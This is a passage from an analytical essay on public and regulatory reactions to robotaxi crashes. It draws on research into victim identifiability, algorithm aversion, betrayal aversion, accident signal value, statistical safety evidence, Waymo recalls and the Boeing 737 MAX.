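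The donation experiments also differ from regulation in a more basic way. Someone who gives money to Rokia expects it to help Rokia, but an investigation of the collision in Santa Monica can only protect other children, and nobody knows who they are. The future lives at stake are statistical whether the regulator restricts the cars or leaves them running.

### The people a safer car saves

The girl in Santa Monica can still affect the decision, because she makes one group of future victims easy to imagine. Anyone who wants stricter rules can point to her and argue that the next child may be less lucky, but people who want the cars to keep running cannot point to anyone the cars saved from a human driver. In the Habitat for Humanity experiment, the charity would eventually choose a family, so the family was unknown only for a while. Someone who avoids a crash because a robotaxi replaced a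 worse driver is never identified and does not know that they avoided one.

Jenni and Loewenstein describe a similar imbalance in the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement. Opponents could name workers who would lose their jobs, while supporters could only estimate how many jobs trade would create.

The imbalance also protects human drivers from new rules. If a city lowers its speed limits, motorists know immediately that they have lost time, but the people who would otherwise have died never find out. The known people and the unknown ones are therefore on different sides in the two cases:

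| Proposed rule | People who can speak from experience | People nobody can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict robotaxis | Those whom robotaxis have hurt, who support the rule | Those whom robotaxis would save, who would lose from it |
| Restrict human drivers | Motorists who would lose time or freedom, many of whom oppose the rule | Those whom the rule would save, who would gain from it |

The table leaves out some people who complicate the pattern. Robotaxi passengers can complain about losing a service, and bereaved families like Lightner's can campaign against dangerous driving. But neither group can identify the people a rule would save or endanger in future.

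The girl in Santa Monica may be the closest example of an identified person whom a robotaxi protected. The car certainly injured her, but if Waymo's model of the collision is right, an attentive human driver would have injured her more seriously.

### One wrongdoer for a whole fleet

The public also reacts to whoever caused the harm. In *The Devil You Know*, Small and Loewenstein (2005) tested whether people punish wrongdoers more harshly when they are identified. Participants in an economic game could spend their own money to reduce the payout of a teammate whose unfair behaviour had harmed them. They punished an identified teammate more than an unidentified one, even though they learned nothing meaningful about the person from the identification. Their self-reported anger accounted for the difference.

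Later evidence suggests that this depends on who is punishing. Blanke and Twardawski, in *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, reviewed the experiments and found that victims were harsher on identified offenders, while uninvolved people were often more lenient towards them. The lenient judgements concerned minor offences, such as littering, and accusations of sexual harassment. Outsiders may be more likely to consider why someone misbehaved when they know the person's name and face. Blanke and Twardawski designed a direct test using a story about a pickpocket. Before they had collected any data, Conry-Murray (2024) approved the plan on behalf of a peer-review group in *Punishing Offenders*.

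More recent experiments complicate this account. Seubert's *Of facts and faces* describes three experiments in which 324 uninvolved people could spend real money to punish an offender or compensate a victim. According to the poster of the results, *Of Facts and Faces* (2026), people punished more when they could see one player, apparently the offender, and compensated more when they could see the other. Written information about the players had no effect. Seeing someone may therefore affect people differently from knowing their name.

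The distinction matters because regulators and most voters are uninvolved in any particular robotaxi crash. If outsiders are lenient towards identified offenders, naming a company should not make them harsher. But residents who feel a company has forced its cars on them might see themselves as victims and react more angrily. Leniency may also apply mainly to people. A legislator who drives can imagine being the motorist who looked away for a second, but would find it harder to sympathise with a company. The experiments described here did not compare an individual driver with a company, so this is a guess.

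A human driver who kills someone is usually identified too, at least to the police, and may be named in the local paper. But the same company is named after each of a fleet's crashes. Anger at a driver in Ohio has nothing to do with the next fatal crash in Nevada, while someone angry about Waymo's cars passing school buses in Austin already has a grievance against the company when another Waymo hits a child in California. Experiments about a single offence do not measure how such anger builds up.

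The GM ignition switch case suggests how much public attention depends on whether deaths can be blamed on a single wrongdoer. The deaths drew little national attention while they looked like separate drivers' mistakes. They drew a great deal once investigators traced them to one company, although GM's concealment of the defect added to the anger.

Sah and Loewenstein mention experiments in which people assigned more blame and punishment to wrongdoers with fewer victims. GM had far more victims than Cruise and paid far more in federal penalties, so those penalties did not follow that pattern.

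A single company gives officials a target for their anger and someone they can order to change, but being the only identified wrongdoer is not enough to bring punishment. After the crashes in San Francisco and Dallas, the public could name only the robotaxi company involved. Officials punished Cruise, which had misled them, but are not known to have punished Waymo.

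## Why people ask more of machines than of human drivers

People can direct their anger at a single company whether it is a bus operator or Waymo. Researchers have tested whether people also hold machines to a stricter standard because they are machines. They describe a driverless car and a human driver with the same safety record, then compare people's answers. People usually ask more of the car. The reasons are less clear, and most of the surveys date from the late 2010s, before the public could hail a car without a driver.

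### Four to five times as safe

The best-known figure comes from a survey of 499 people in one Chinese city. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) concluded that respondents wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. The researchers worked this out from the answers of two separate groups. No participant gave that number or compared the two kinds of car.

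In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent explain the derivation and repeat it with 549 people in South Korea. One group judged ordinary traffic, and the other judged a future in which self-driving cars did the daily driving. Both groups read a series of yearly risks of dying in a road crash, ranging from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. They rated each risk "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept", and the researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance.

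They then fitted a curve for each group, showing how the share of people who accepted a risk fell as the risk grew. They used the curves to find the risk that any given share of people would accept. In China, half the participants accepted a yearly death risk of about 1 in 480,000 from human drivers but only 1 in 2 million from self-driving cars, a ratio of 4.2. The researchers repeated this for shares between 30% and 80%, and the table shows the average ratios.

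| Type of harm | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Death | 4.7 | 5.5 |

This method can turn a modest difference of opinion into a large ratio. Suppose that each tenfold cut in deaths persuades another 15 people in every 100 to accept a type of car, and that at every level of risk, 10 fewer people in every 100 accept self-driving cars than human-driven ones. Deaths would have to fall by a factor of about 4.6 for self-driving cars to be accepted equally. If people paid less attention to the numbers, so that a tenfold cut persuaded only 10 in every 100, the ratio would be 10. Most people find it hard to tell such tiny risks apart, so the ratios may partly reflect confusion.

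The answers are also a poor guide to what people put up with. China's road death rate was about 90 times the rate that half the Chinese participants said they would accept from human drivers, and South Korea's was about 8 times the rate that half the South Koreans said they would. People in both countries travel by car anyway. The ratio between the rates accepted for self-driving and human-driven cars may be more reliable than either rate, because both groups probably overstated their demands in the same way.

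As a check, Liu and colleagues asked 120 young South Koreans about a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe as the average driver. They rated their willingness to ride in it 5.6 on a ten-point scale. One earlier group had given 6.0 to a human-driven taxi of average safety, and another had given 4.6 to an equally safe self-driving taxi. The gap between 5.6 and 6.0 was not statistically significant, but with so few people this is weak evidence that the safer self-driving taxi and the human-driven one were equally acceptable.

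For injuries, Waymo's cars already meet the level of safety people demand. By the company's own benchmark, they have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe. The IIHS team's figures give a ratio of 5.3. The ratio for deaths is still unknown, and Americans may want more safety than people in China and South Korea do. But if regulators were only enforcing a demand of this size, Waymo's injury record would satisfy it, so the demand does not explain why one minor injury in Santa Monica led to a federal investigation.

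### Most drivers think they are better than average

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 people to find out why people ask more of self-driving cars than of human drivers. In the first, 1,745 Americans said how safe a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would get in. Half imagined a self-driving car, and half imagined a human driver whose company had measured how safely its drivers drove. They answered with a percentage of crashes avoided, from 0% (the average driver's record) to 100% (no crashes).

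Only 11% of respondents said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. A RAND report had recently favoured allowing self-driving cars on the roads once they were about that safe, because waiting for near-perfect ones would lead to more deaths.

Participants also estimated what share of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. Shariff and colleagues see this as an example of the *better-than-average effect*, the tendency of most people to rate themselves above average.

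The answer could be true for most drivers, because a few dangerous ones can pull the average down. If one of ten drivers has 11 crashes and the other nine have one each, the total is 20. Those nine could truthfully say that crashes would halve if everyone drove like them. Some participants may also have misread the awkward question as asking where they ranked among drivers.

The second survey, of 896 Americans, dealt with both problems by asking people directly what share of American drivers they thought they were safer than. Only half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver, but the median answer was 76%, which means at least half of the respondents placed themselves in the top quarter.

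In both surveys, people who rated their own driving highly also demanded more safety from a self-driving car. They may have been comparing the car with themselves, since a driver who is much safer than average would gain little from a machine only slightly safer than average. The link could also arise partly because some people choose high numbers on any scale, and the two questions came one after the other.

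The third study tested whether people demand so much of machines because they overrate their own driving. In May 2018, two months after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Shariff and colleagues recruited 1,925 people online and taught half of them about the better-than-average effect, using driving as one of the examples. The lesson lowered people's ratings of their own safety. On average, those who had it rated themselves safer than 61% of drivers, while the rest said 73%.

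After the lesson, people also demanded less safety from a human driver before accepting a ride. They demanded only slightly less from a self-driving car than people who had not had the lesson, and the difference was not statistically detectable. Across the whole study, people wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers on average, and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. These figures are ranks, so a car safer than 79% of drivers would not necessarily have 79% fewer crashes than the average driver.

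If people judged machines against their own driving, a lower opinion of that driving should have reduced what they demanded of machines. Any reduction may have been too small to detect. The better-than-average effect therefore helps explain why people are reluctant to let anyone else drive them, but it is a weak explanation for why they ask more of a machine than of a stranger.

### Algorithm aversion or reasonable doubt

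The extra demand on machines is an example of *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on an automated system that performs as well as or better than a human. Psychologists had already found it in forecasts of students' performance and in medical diagnosis. The aversion tends to be stronger when people feel they have less control over the automated decision, so it would be particularly strong toward a car that passengers can't steer.

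The aversion is not universal. In the first American survey, people were less willing to ride in a self-driving car than with an equally safe human when both were 75% or 90% safer than average. When both were 50% safer, the difference was too small to be sure of. At the lowest levels of safety, more people would ride in the self-driving car than with the human. In the second survey, 19 people would ride in a self-driving car even if it ranked among the worst drivers in the country, while only one would accept a human driver that bad. Shariff and colleagues suspect that these people were enthusiasts who would try the technology whatever its safety record.

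Whether the aversion is a mistake depends partly on whether participants believed what the researchers told them about the car. Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese university students to imagine a taxi as safe as the average human driver. Some read that a person drove the taxi, and others read that it drove itself. They answered questions on ten-point scales, and 273 South Korean students later answered the same questions.

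| Average rating out of 10 | China: human driver | China: self-driving | South Korea: human driver | South Korea: self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the taxi's driving | 6.4 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Fear and dread | 4.0 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Acceptance of the trip's risk | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

In both countries, lower trust accounted for people's lower acceptance of the self-driving taxi's risk. The taxi also caused much more fear, but fear did not account for the lower acceptance. Fear mattered more when the researchers asked the South Koreans whether they would be willing to ride. Participants reported their trust, fear and acceptance in the same questionnaire, so the analysis cannot prove that one caused another. But it suggests that people's reasons for not riding in a self-driving taxi may differ from their reasons for finding its risks unacceptable. The judgment about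 risk is closer to what a regulator has to decide.

Participants may have trusted the driverless taxi less because they doubted that the two taxis were equally safe. They would have had some reason to, because no driverless fleet had a long public record in the late 2010s. Some of what looks like a bias against machines may therefore have been ordinary doubt about an unproven claim. Such doubt should fade as driverless cars build up a good record, but a dislike of being driven by a machine might remain however safe the cars became.

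### When a safety device does the harm

People also react strongly when something meant to protect them hurts them instead. *Betrayal aversion* is a strong dislike of having one's trust broken, and some psychologists apply the idea to products as well as people. The standard example is a choice between two cars that differ only in their airbags. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) traces this example to a 2003 experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff.

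Participants in one study chose between two airbags. With the first, a driver in a serious crash had a 2% chance of dying. With the second, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the force of the airbag would kill a driver who would otherwise have survived. More than two-thirds of the participants chose the first, although it nearly doubled their risk of death. When the choice was only between a 2% risk and a 1.01% risk, people took the smaller one, so they had not misunderstood the numbers.

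Koehler and Gershoff doubted that this choice was a mistake. An airbag that kills a driver can also destroy the family's trust in carmakers and safety agencies, and people may reasonably accept some extra risk to avoid that. But almost twice the risk of death is a lot to accept, and a regulator who applied the same preference to a whole country would let many more people die.

Supporters of driverless cars often promote them as safety devices, though they are not exactly that. Supporters have promised that automation will remove 90% or more of road deaths. Shariff and colleagues argue that such promises could make a later crash feel like a betrayal. They also criticise the usual figure of 94%, which is the share of road deaths for which investigators named human error as the immediate cause. The promise therefore assumes that automation would prevent all of those deaths and cause none of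 its own.

No participant in the airbag experiment was choosing a driverless car, so we can only guess that people would react to one in the same way. The reaction also depends on the circumstances. Koehler and Gershoff's *Safety First?* reports five studies in which people made safer choices when something reduced their emotional response, such as seeing pictures of the risks or choosing for someone else. Regulators choose for other people and usually have statistics in front of them, so they may feel less betrayed by a robotaxi crash than the passengers would.

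People also differ in how they respond to the risk of betrayal, at least when the betrayer would be a person. Aimone and colleagues had 56 students decide whether to trust a partner who might keep most of their money, or to take the same gamble with chance deciding the result. About 45% wanted better odds to trust the partner than to leave the result to chance, while 32% wanted the reverse.

### Who gets the blame

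People do not always blame a machine more than a person for the same mistake. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, using imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A main driver and a backup driver shared control of the car, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

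Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the study, warned in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to clear carmakers of blame for such crashes. Regulators might then have to correct a "public under-reaction" rather than the overreaction that people usually worry about.

In the Tempe crash, both Uber's software and its human operator made errors, and prosecutors charged only the operator. This is what one would expect from the experiment, but the case is only an illustration because the prosecutors had legal reasons for their decision.

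In a 2019 experiment cited by Liu and colleagues, however, people judged crashes involving self-driving cars to be more severe and less acceptable than equivalent crashes of conventional cars. The two results are compatible, because that experiment measured how bad a crash seemed, while Awad and colleagues measured whom people blamed for it. A person can blame mainly the human operator and still find the crash more alarming because a computer was involved.

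A robotaxi has no human driver to share the blame, so the closest match in the study by Awad and colleagues is a crash in which only the machine made an error. Participants blamed the machine for such a crash about as much as they would have blamed a person, which is evidence against a general tendency to blame machines more. The study also found that people blamed the machine less than the driver when both made errors. That result applies to systems such as Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which a person has to supervise. If jurors think like the participants, they may be too forgiving of faults in those systems, and perhaps also of AI that drafts a diagnosis for a doctor to approve.

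### What people say and what they ride in

All these demands come from survey answers, and most participants had never seen a driverless car. The share of Americans who told the American Automobile Association (AAA) they were too afraid to ride in one rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, according to Shariff and colleagues. Herzberg died between the two polls. By early 2025 the figure had returned to about six in ten, and only 13% of drivers told AAA they would trust such a car.

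Waymo still grew quickly, to around 500,000 rides a week, but that growth does not show that most Americans have changed their minds. Even if each ride carried a different adult, only about one American adult in 500 would ride in any given week. Most of the country has no robotaxis, so many people who would gladly use one can't.

The growth also doesn't prove the earlier surveys wrong. Someone who said in 2018 that they would ride only in a car that avoided 80% of the average driver's crashes could get into a Waymo today without contradicting themselves, at least if they counted injury crashes. The surveys would have failed as predictions if many people had accepted a car that was only 10% safer, but no company with a public record has offered one.

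Ridership suggests that safety is only part of the decision to ride. The surveys asked people to set a safety level but left out the fare, the waiting time and the pleasure of having the car to oneself. Shariff and colleagues suggested that companies might attract more passengers by talking less about safety, partly because even extreme safety promises left many of the people they surveyed unpersuaded.

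Riding in a self-driving car may also change people's minds. Many stories describe nervous passengers who relax within minutes, and sometimes come to trust the car too much. We can't tell how common this is from polls that compare people who have ridden with people who have not, because the least frightened people are likely to ride first. A better test would be to survey the same people before and after their first ride, and again after a widely reported crash. A passenger with 50 uneventful trips may react to the crash quite differently from a voter who has only seen the video.

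Refusing to ride in a robotaxi is also different from wanting robotaxis banned. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reviews research in which Americans preferred less automation for themselves than for others because they thought well of their own driving. Such a person might never get into a robotaxi but be happy for worse drivers to use one. Pedestrians, meanwhile, share the street with robotaxis whether or not they would ride in one. Surveys of whether people would accept a ride are therefore weak evidence of what they want the law to allow.

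### Bad human drivers and opinions of AI

Rafe and Das tested whether people judge driverless cars against the drivers around them. If they do, those most worried about bad driving should think best of automation. The study used a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults from August 2024. Rafe and Das combined people's ratings of six local problems, including speeding, drunk driving and phone use, into one measure of concern, and compared it with whether each person thought AI would be worse than a human at driving someone, about as good or better.

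Concern about local driving had two opposite effects on people's opinion of AI as a driver. Among people with similar attitudes to AI in general, each extra unit of concern went with an opinion about 0.04 points higher on a four-point scale. But people who were more concerned also tended to be warier of AI in general, which lowered their opinion of its driving by about 0.03 points. The total effect was so close to zero that it could easily be chance.

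Even the small positive effect may have little to do with driving. People who worried more about local drivers also had a higher opinion of AI as a news writer, and that link was stronger than the one for AI driving. Concern about bad driving is unlikely to make people prefer news written by AI. The measure also recorded only how serious people thought the problems were at the time, so it could not show whether worsening driving changes people's views.

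A favourable attitude to AI in general was a stronger predictor than concern about local driving, with an effect about nine times as large. Pointing out how badly people drive may therefore do little to win support for robotaxis, because people seem to judge AI drivers mainly by what they already think of AI.

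## What one accident reveals about a new technology

Even a regulator who cared only about preventing deaths could have good reason to investigate an injury caused by a robotaxi and leave an identical injury caused by a human driver to the local police. The robotaxi injury may be the first sign of a fault in thousands of other cars, while the regulator would learn almost nothing from one more crash by a human driver. This is the strongest argument that the unequal response is partly rational.

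### Many deaths at once

An older argument is that society minds 100 deaths in one accident more than 100 separate deaths. Risk analysts turned this idea into a formula, in which the harm to society from an accident that kills N people is N to the power *a*. If *a* is 1, an accident that kills 100 people counts the same as 100 accidents that kill one person each. If *a* is 2, it counts as much as 10,000 single deaths, and if *a* is 0.5, only 10.

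Analysts usually assumed that *a* was above 1, because a disaster can overwhelm hospitals or destroy a community. A value below 1 would fit the experiment in which people offered no more to save eight dying children than to save one. But it is hard to defend as policy, because each additional victim would count for less than the one before.

In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) argued against choosing any value of *a*. They gave people a choice between keeping total deaths as low as possible and avoiding a single large disaster, and more than 70% chose the lower total. When the death toll was uncertain, the share who preferred to avoid the disaster rose from under 30% to about 43%. Some of the apparent fear of large accidents may therefore be a fear that the real toll will be worse than forecast.

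Later research supports this conclusion. Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies of whether people prefer a narrower range of possible losses when the average loss stays the same. Someone with this preference would choose ten certain deaths over a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths, although both average ten. The review found more evidence against this preference than for it.

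The formula would not explain the treatment of robotaxis anyway. One to any power is one, so by the formula a robotaxi that kills one pedestrian does society the same harm as a motorist who kills one. The value of *a* would matter only if many cars crashed together.

### Signal value

Slovic and his co-authors suggested that people respond to an accident's *signal value*, which is how much it reveals about the chance of further accidents of the same kind. Suppose a bus skids on ice and 27 people die. Everyone already knew that buses can skid on ice, so the crash is no reason to think buses are more dangerous. Now suppose the steering fails on a new model of car and three people die. Every car of that model may have the same design flaw, so more of them may crash.

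The team asked people to rate how informative various imagined accidents would be. The ratings did not follow the death tolls.

| Imagined accident | Deaths | How informative people thought it |
|---|---|---|
| A meteorite hits a stadium | 4,000 | Less |
| Two jumbo jets collide on a runway | 600 | Less |
| A bus skids on ice and leaves the road | 27 | Less |
| An engine falls off a jet during take-off | 300 | More |
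| The steering fails on a new model of car | 3 | More |
| A well-known brand of food causes botulism | 2 | More |
| A reactor core partly melts, but the radiation stays inside the plant | 1 | More |

The two aviation accidents have different implications for other aircraft. A runway collision may come from a misunderstanding between one crew and one controller, but if an engine falls off a jet, mechanics should check the engines on every jet of that type.

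These ratings measure what people expected to learn from an accident, which may be more or less than an expert would learn. Slovic later found that the accidents people considered most informative tended to come from hazards high on both dread and unknown risk. Some seemingly irrational fear of a new technology may therefore reflect a reasonable guess that more accidents will follow the first.

### Three Mile Island

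The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 is the standard example of an accident with a high signal value. Pumps that supplied cooling water stopped, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor, as designed. The valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that it had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

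The accident probably killed nobody, but it gave regulators two good reasons to worry about other plants. One was statistical. A 1975 government study had estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By 1979, American power reactors had run for a total of roughly 500 years, so if the estimate was right, the chance of a meltdown by then was only 2% or 3%. One accident could not prove the estimate wrong, but it made a higher rate much more likely.

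The other reason was that the cause was not unique to Three Mile Island. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. But that reactor was running at low power, and they discovered the open valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged the company to warn its other customers, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse incident had almost as much signal value as the meltdown, but it attracted almost no attention because it did no harm.

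After the meltdown, regulators required better instruments and training, and the electricity companies set up an institute to share reports of such incidents. The accident clearly justified these changes. It was weaker support for abandoning nuclear power, because the containment building kept nearly all the radiation inside even with half the core melted. People who treat an accident as a signal should count the safeguards that worked as well as those that failed.

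### How many miles show that a car is safe

How much a robotaxi death reveals depends on how far robotaxis have already driven. Suppose human drivers have 1.1 fatalities per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate in 2025. A fleet that was exactly as dangerous would have 1.1 deaths in 100 million miles on average, but it would have none about a third of the time, simply by luck. The chance of such luck shrinks with distance:

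chance of no deaths = e^(−1.1 × miles ÷ 100 million)

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving about 270 million miles without a death. A fleet that drives this far without a death has therefore shown, at the 95% confidence level, that it is safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, did this calculation in *Driving to safety* (2016) and got 275 million miles, because they used the slightly lower human death rate of 2013.

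Waymo's cars had driven about that far by the end of June 2026. This does not settle the matter, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads, and at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo.

Once a fleet has had some deaths, the distance it must drive to prove it is safer than human drivers depends on how much safer it is. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with 20% fewer deaths would need 11 billion miles to have a good chance of proving any advantage, because the two death rates are so close. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths would need about 570 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about six deaths, and the fleet would probably have no more than two.

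Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. Kalra and Paddock found that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A regulator can therefore know a good deal about a fleet's injuries while its death rate is still very uncertain, as with Waymo.

Kalra and Paddock thought test-driving could never show how often self-driving cars kill people before the cars went on sale. In their example, 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo added around 50 million miles in one quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would cover the same distance in less than a year and a half. But it reached that pace by carrying the public, so Kalra and Paddock were right that regulators would have to let the cars onto the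 road before anyone could know their death rate.

### How much one death should change the estimate

A regulator who learns of a fatal crash needs to know how much to revise an earlier estimate of the cars' safety. Bayesian statistics can calculate this by giving the earlier estimate, called the prior, a weight and combining it with the new evidence.

The following deaths and distances are hypothetical. Suppose a regulator initially guesses that a robotaxi fleet is about as dangerous as human drivers, and gives this guess the same weight as a record of one death in 91 million miles. Statisticians would describe this as a gamma prior, and it makes the arithmetic simple:

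estimated death rate = (1 + deaths) ÷ (91 million + miles driven)

The table compares a new fleet whose first death comes after 5 million miles with an experienced fleet whose first death comes after 220 million. The rates are deaths per 100 million miles.

| | New fleet | Experienced fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate just before the death | 1.04 | 0.32 |
| Estimated rate just after | 2.1 | 0.64 |
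| Chance that the fleet is more dangerous than human drivers, before | 35% | 3% |
| The same chance, after | 72% | 14% |

The death doubles the estimated rate for both fleets. The new fleet's rate rises to almost twice that of human drivers, while the experienced fleet's is still about 40% below the human rate. A regulator would have good reason to stop the new fleet from expanding, or even to suspend it. Suspending the experienced fleet on this evidence alone would probably put passengers into more dangerous cars.

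By contrast, one more death caused by a human driver barely changes the estimated risk of human driving. If 36,641 people had died on American roads in 2025 instead of 36,640, the death rate would have risen by less than 0.003%. A regulator can therefore respond more strongly to the robotaxi death without valuing that victim's life more highly.

The new fleet would have to drive another 96 million miles without a death to bring its estimated rate back to 1.04. The experienced fleet would need another 311 million to return to 0.32, because its earlier estimate was much lower.

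The results depend heavily on the regulator's initial guess. If that guess had carried ten times as much weight, equal to ten deaths in 910 million miles, the new fleet's fatal accident would have raised the estimate only to 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A single accident has a high signal value only when people know little about the technology, and regulators can honestly disagree about how much they know.

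Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, showed how much this disagreement matters. They imagined a company that aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure that the company has succeeded would need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, while an assessor who is only 10% sure would need 476 million. The method is deliberately cautious because it assumes the worst about anything the assessor's stated belief doesn't specify.

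A company might justify high initial confidence with simulations, or with a backup system that can stop the car safely and is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. But the company produces most of this evidence itself, and a regulator that cannot inspect it has little reason to be 90% confident. The need for caution after a first death therefore depends partly on how much the company has let outsiders check.

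The cause of a death matters too. The Dallas crash belongs in any comparison of death rates, but it is weak evidence of a software fault because another driver hit the man first. It would be far more worrying if a robotaxi killed a pedestrian it had failed to recognise, even though each death would add one to the total.

### One fault in every car

The calculations so far treat every mile as a separate test. This is a reasonable approximation for human drivers, but the cars in a fleet run the same software and can make the same mistake.

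On December 11, 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the cars had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because of the odd angle between the two trucks. A shared fault was the obvious explanation for two Waymo cars hitting the same pickup, whereas if two human drivers had hit it, it would probably have been a coincidence or a sign that the tow truck's driver was doing something very dangerous.

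Suppose a software fault causes a crash only in a situation that each car encounters once every ten years. A motorist with the same weakness would have a few such crashes in a lifetime. A fleet of 3,000 cars would have 300 a year, or 2,000 a year if the company expanded to 20,000 cars without correcting the fault. The first crash is therefore a warning about many others, including crashes of cars not yet built.

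When a fleet's cars share a fault, a software update can also fix it in all of them, whereas investigating a human driver's crash cannot correct every other driver. Waymo began installing new software nine days after the Phoenix collisions and had updated the whole fleet by January 12, 2024.

Even a minor injury is worth investigating if the findings could lead to a repair, because information about a danger is useful only if someone can act on it. In Santa Monica, NHTSA asked whether a Waymo drove too fast past a school. The answer applies to every car in the fleet because the software chooses the speed the same way each time, and the company could lower that speed everywhere with one update.

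Human drivers share faults too, since many of them drink, speed and use phones, but everyone already knows about these faults. A drunk driver's fatal crash has little signal value because people learn nothing new from it, although drunk driving kills far more people than any software fault has. A new fault in an ordinary car can have high signal value. NHTSA should have paid more attention to the early airbag failures in GM's small cars, even though people were driving them.

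One repair fixes every car only if the company has found the right fault and the repair works. Waymo's school-bus repair may not have worked, since its cars kept passing stopped buses afterwards. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one of the violations recorded in Austin, in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. A violation after a repair is a stronger warning than the original one, because it suggests that the company does not fully understand the fault.

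Shared software also makes a fleet's safety harder to predict. Human drivers mostly crash independently of one another, so luck alone would rarely move a yearly total of 36,640 deaths by more than about 1%. But a fleet could go for years without a death and then have many in one day because of a faulty update. A good record is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because it covers only the software the cars were running and the conditions they met. If people care mainly about the total, though, many deaths in one day are no worse than the same number spread over years.

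Zhao and colleagues estimated how much of a good safety record carries over to a new version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to satisfy their more confident assessor. An assessor who is certain the new version is no worse needs no further testing. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and one who is only 80% sure needs about 170 million. The same calculation applies when a company moves its cars to a new city. An update that only corrects how cars respond to angled trucks should therefore keep most of the old record's value, while a complete redesign should keep much less.

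Other AI systems share faults in the same way. When millions of people use one chatbot, a dangerous answer given to one of them may also be given to thousands of others. But developers may find it harder to be sure they have fixed the fault, because people can ask for the same advice in countless ways.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators can also respond too weakly to a first accident. In October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had led MCAS, flight software installed on every 737 MAX, to push the nose down repeatedly.

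The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, issued an emergency directive on November 7 about how pilots should respond. On December 3 it finished estimating how many fatal crashes would follow if nobody corrected the software. It predicted at least 15 more over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the rate as about one every two or three years.

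The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Steve Dickson, who later led the agency, told Congress that officials had believed the directive was enough, according to Aerospace America. On March 10, 2019, a 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, 14 weeks after the FAA finished its estimate. Airlines had fewer than 400 MAXs at the time. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to FlightGlobal.

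FAA officials and the agency's critics disagreed about the signal value of the Java Sea crash. In February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, called it a "one off" and blamed the pilots, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. But the crash, like the faulty steering and unlike the bus on ice, revealed a danger in other aircraft. Boeing had evidence of this danger before the model carried passengers. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic", but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

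The FAA had acted faster in 1979, when an engine fell off a DC-10 taking off from Chicago and 273 people died. Inspectors found cracks in the engine mounts of other planes of the same model, and within two weeks of the crash the agency had grounded every DC-10 in the country.

The FAA could not have known that another crash would follow so soon, but its own forecast of a fatal crash every two or three years from a single fault was already a strong reason to ground the aircraft until Boeing had corrected it. The deaths on the flight in Ethiopia show that regulators do not always overreact to a new technology's first accident. An expert panel of the National Academies of Sciences later made 13 recommendations for improving how the FAA assesses such risks.

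### When the extra caution should end

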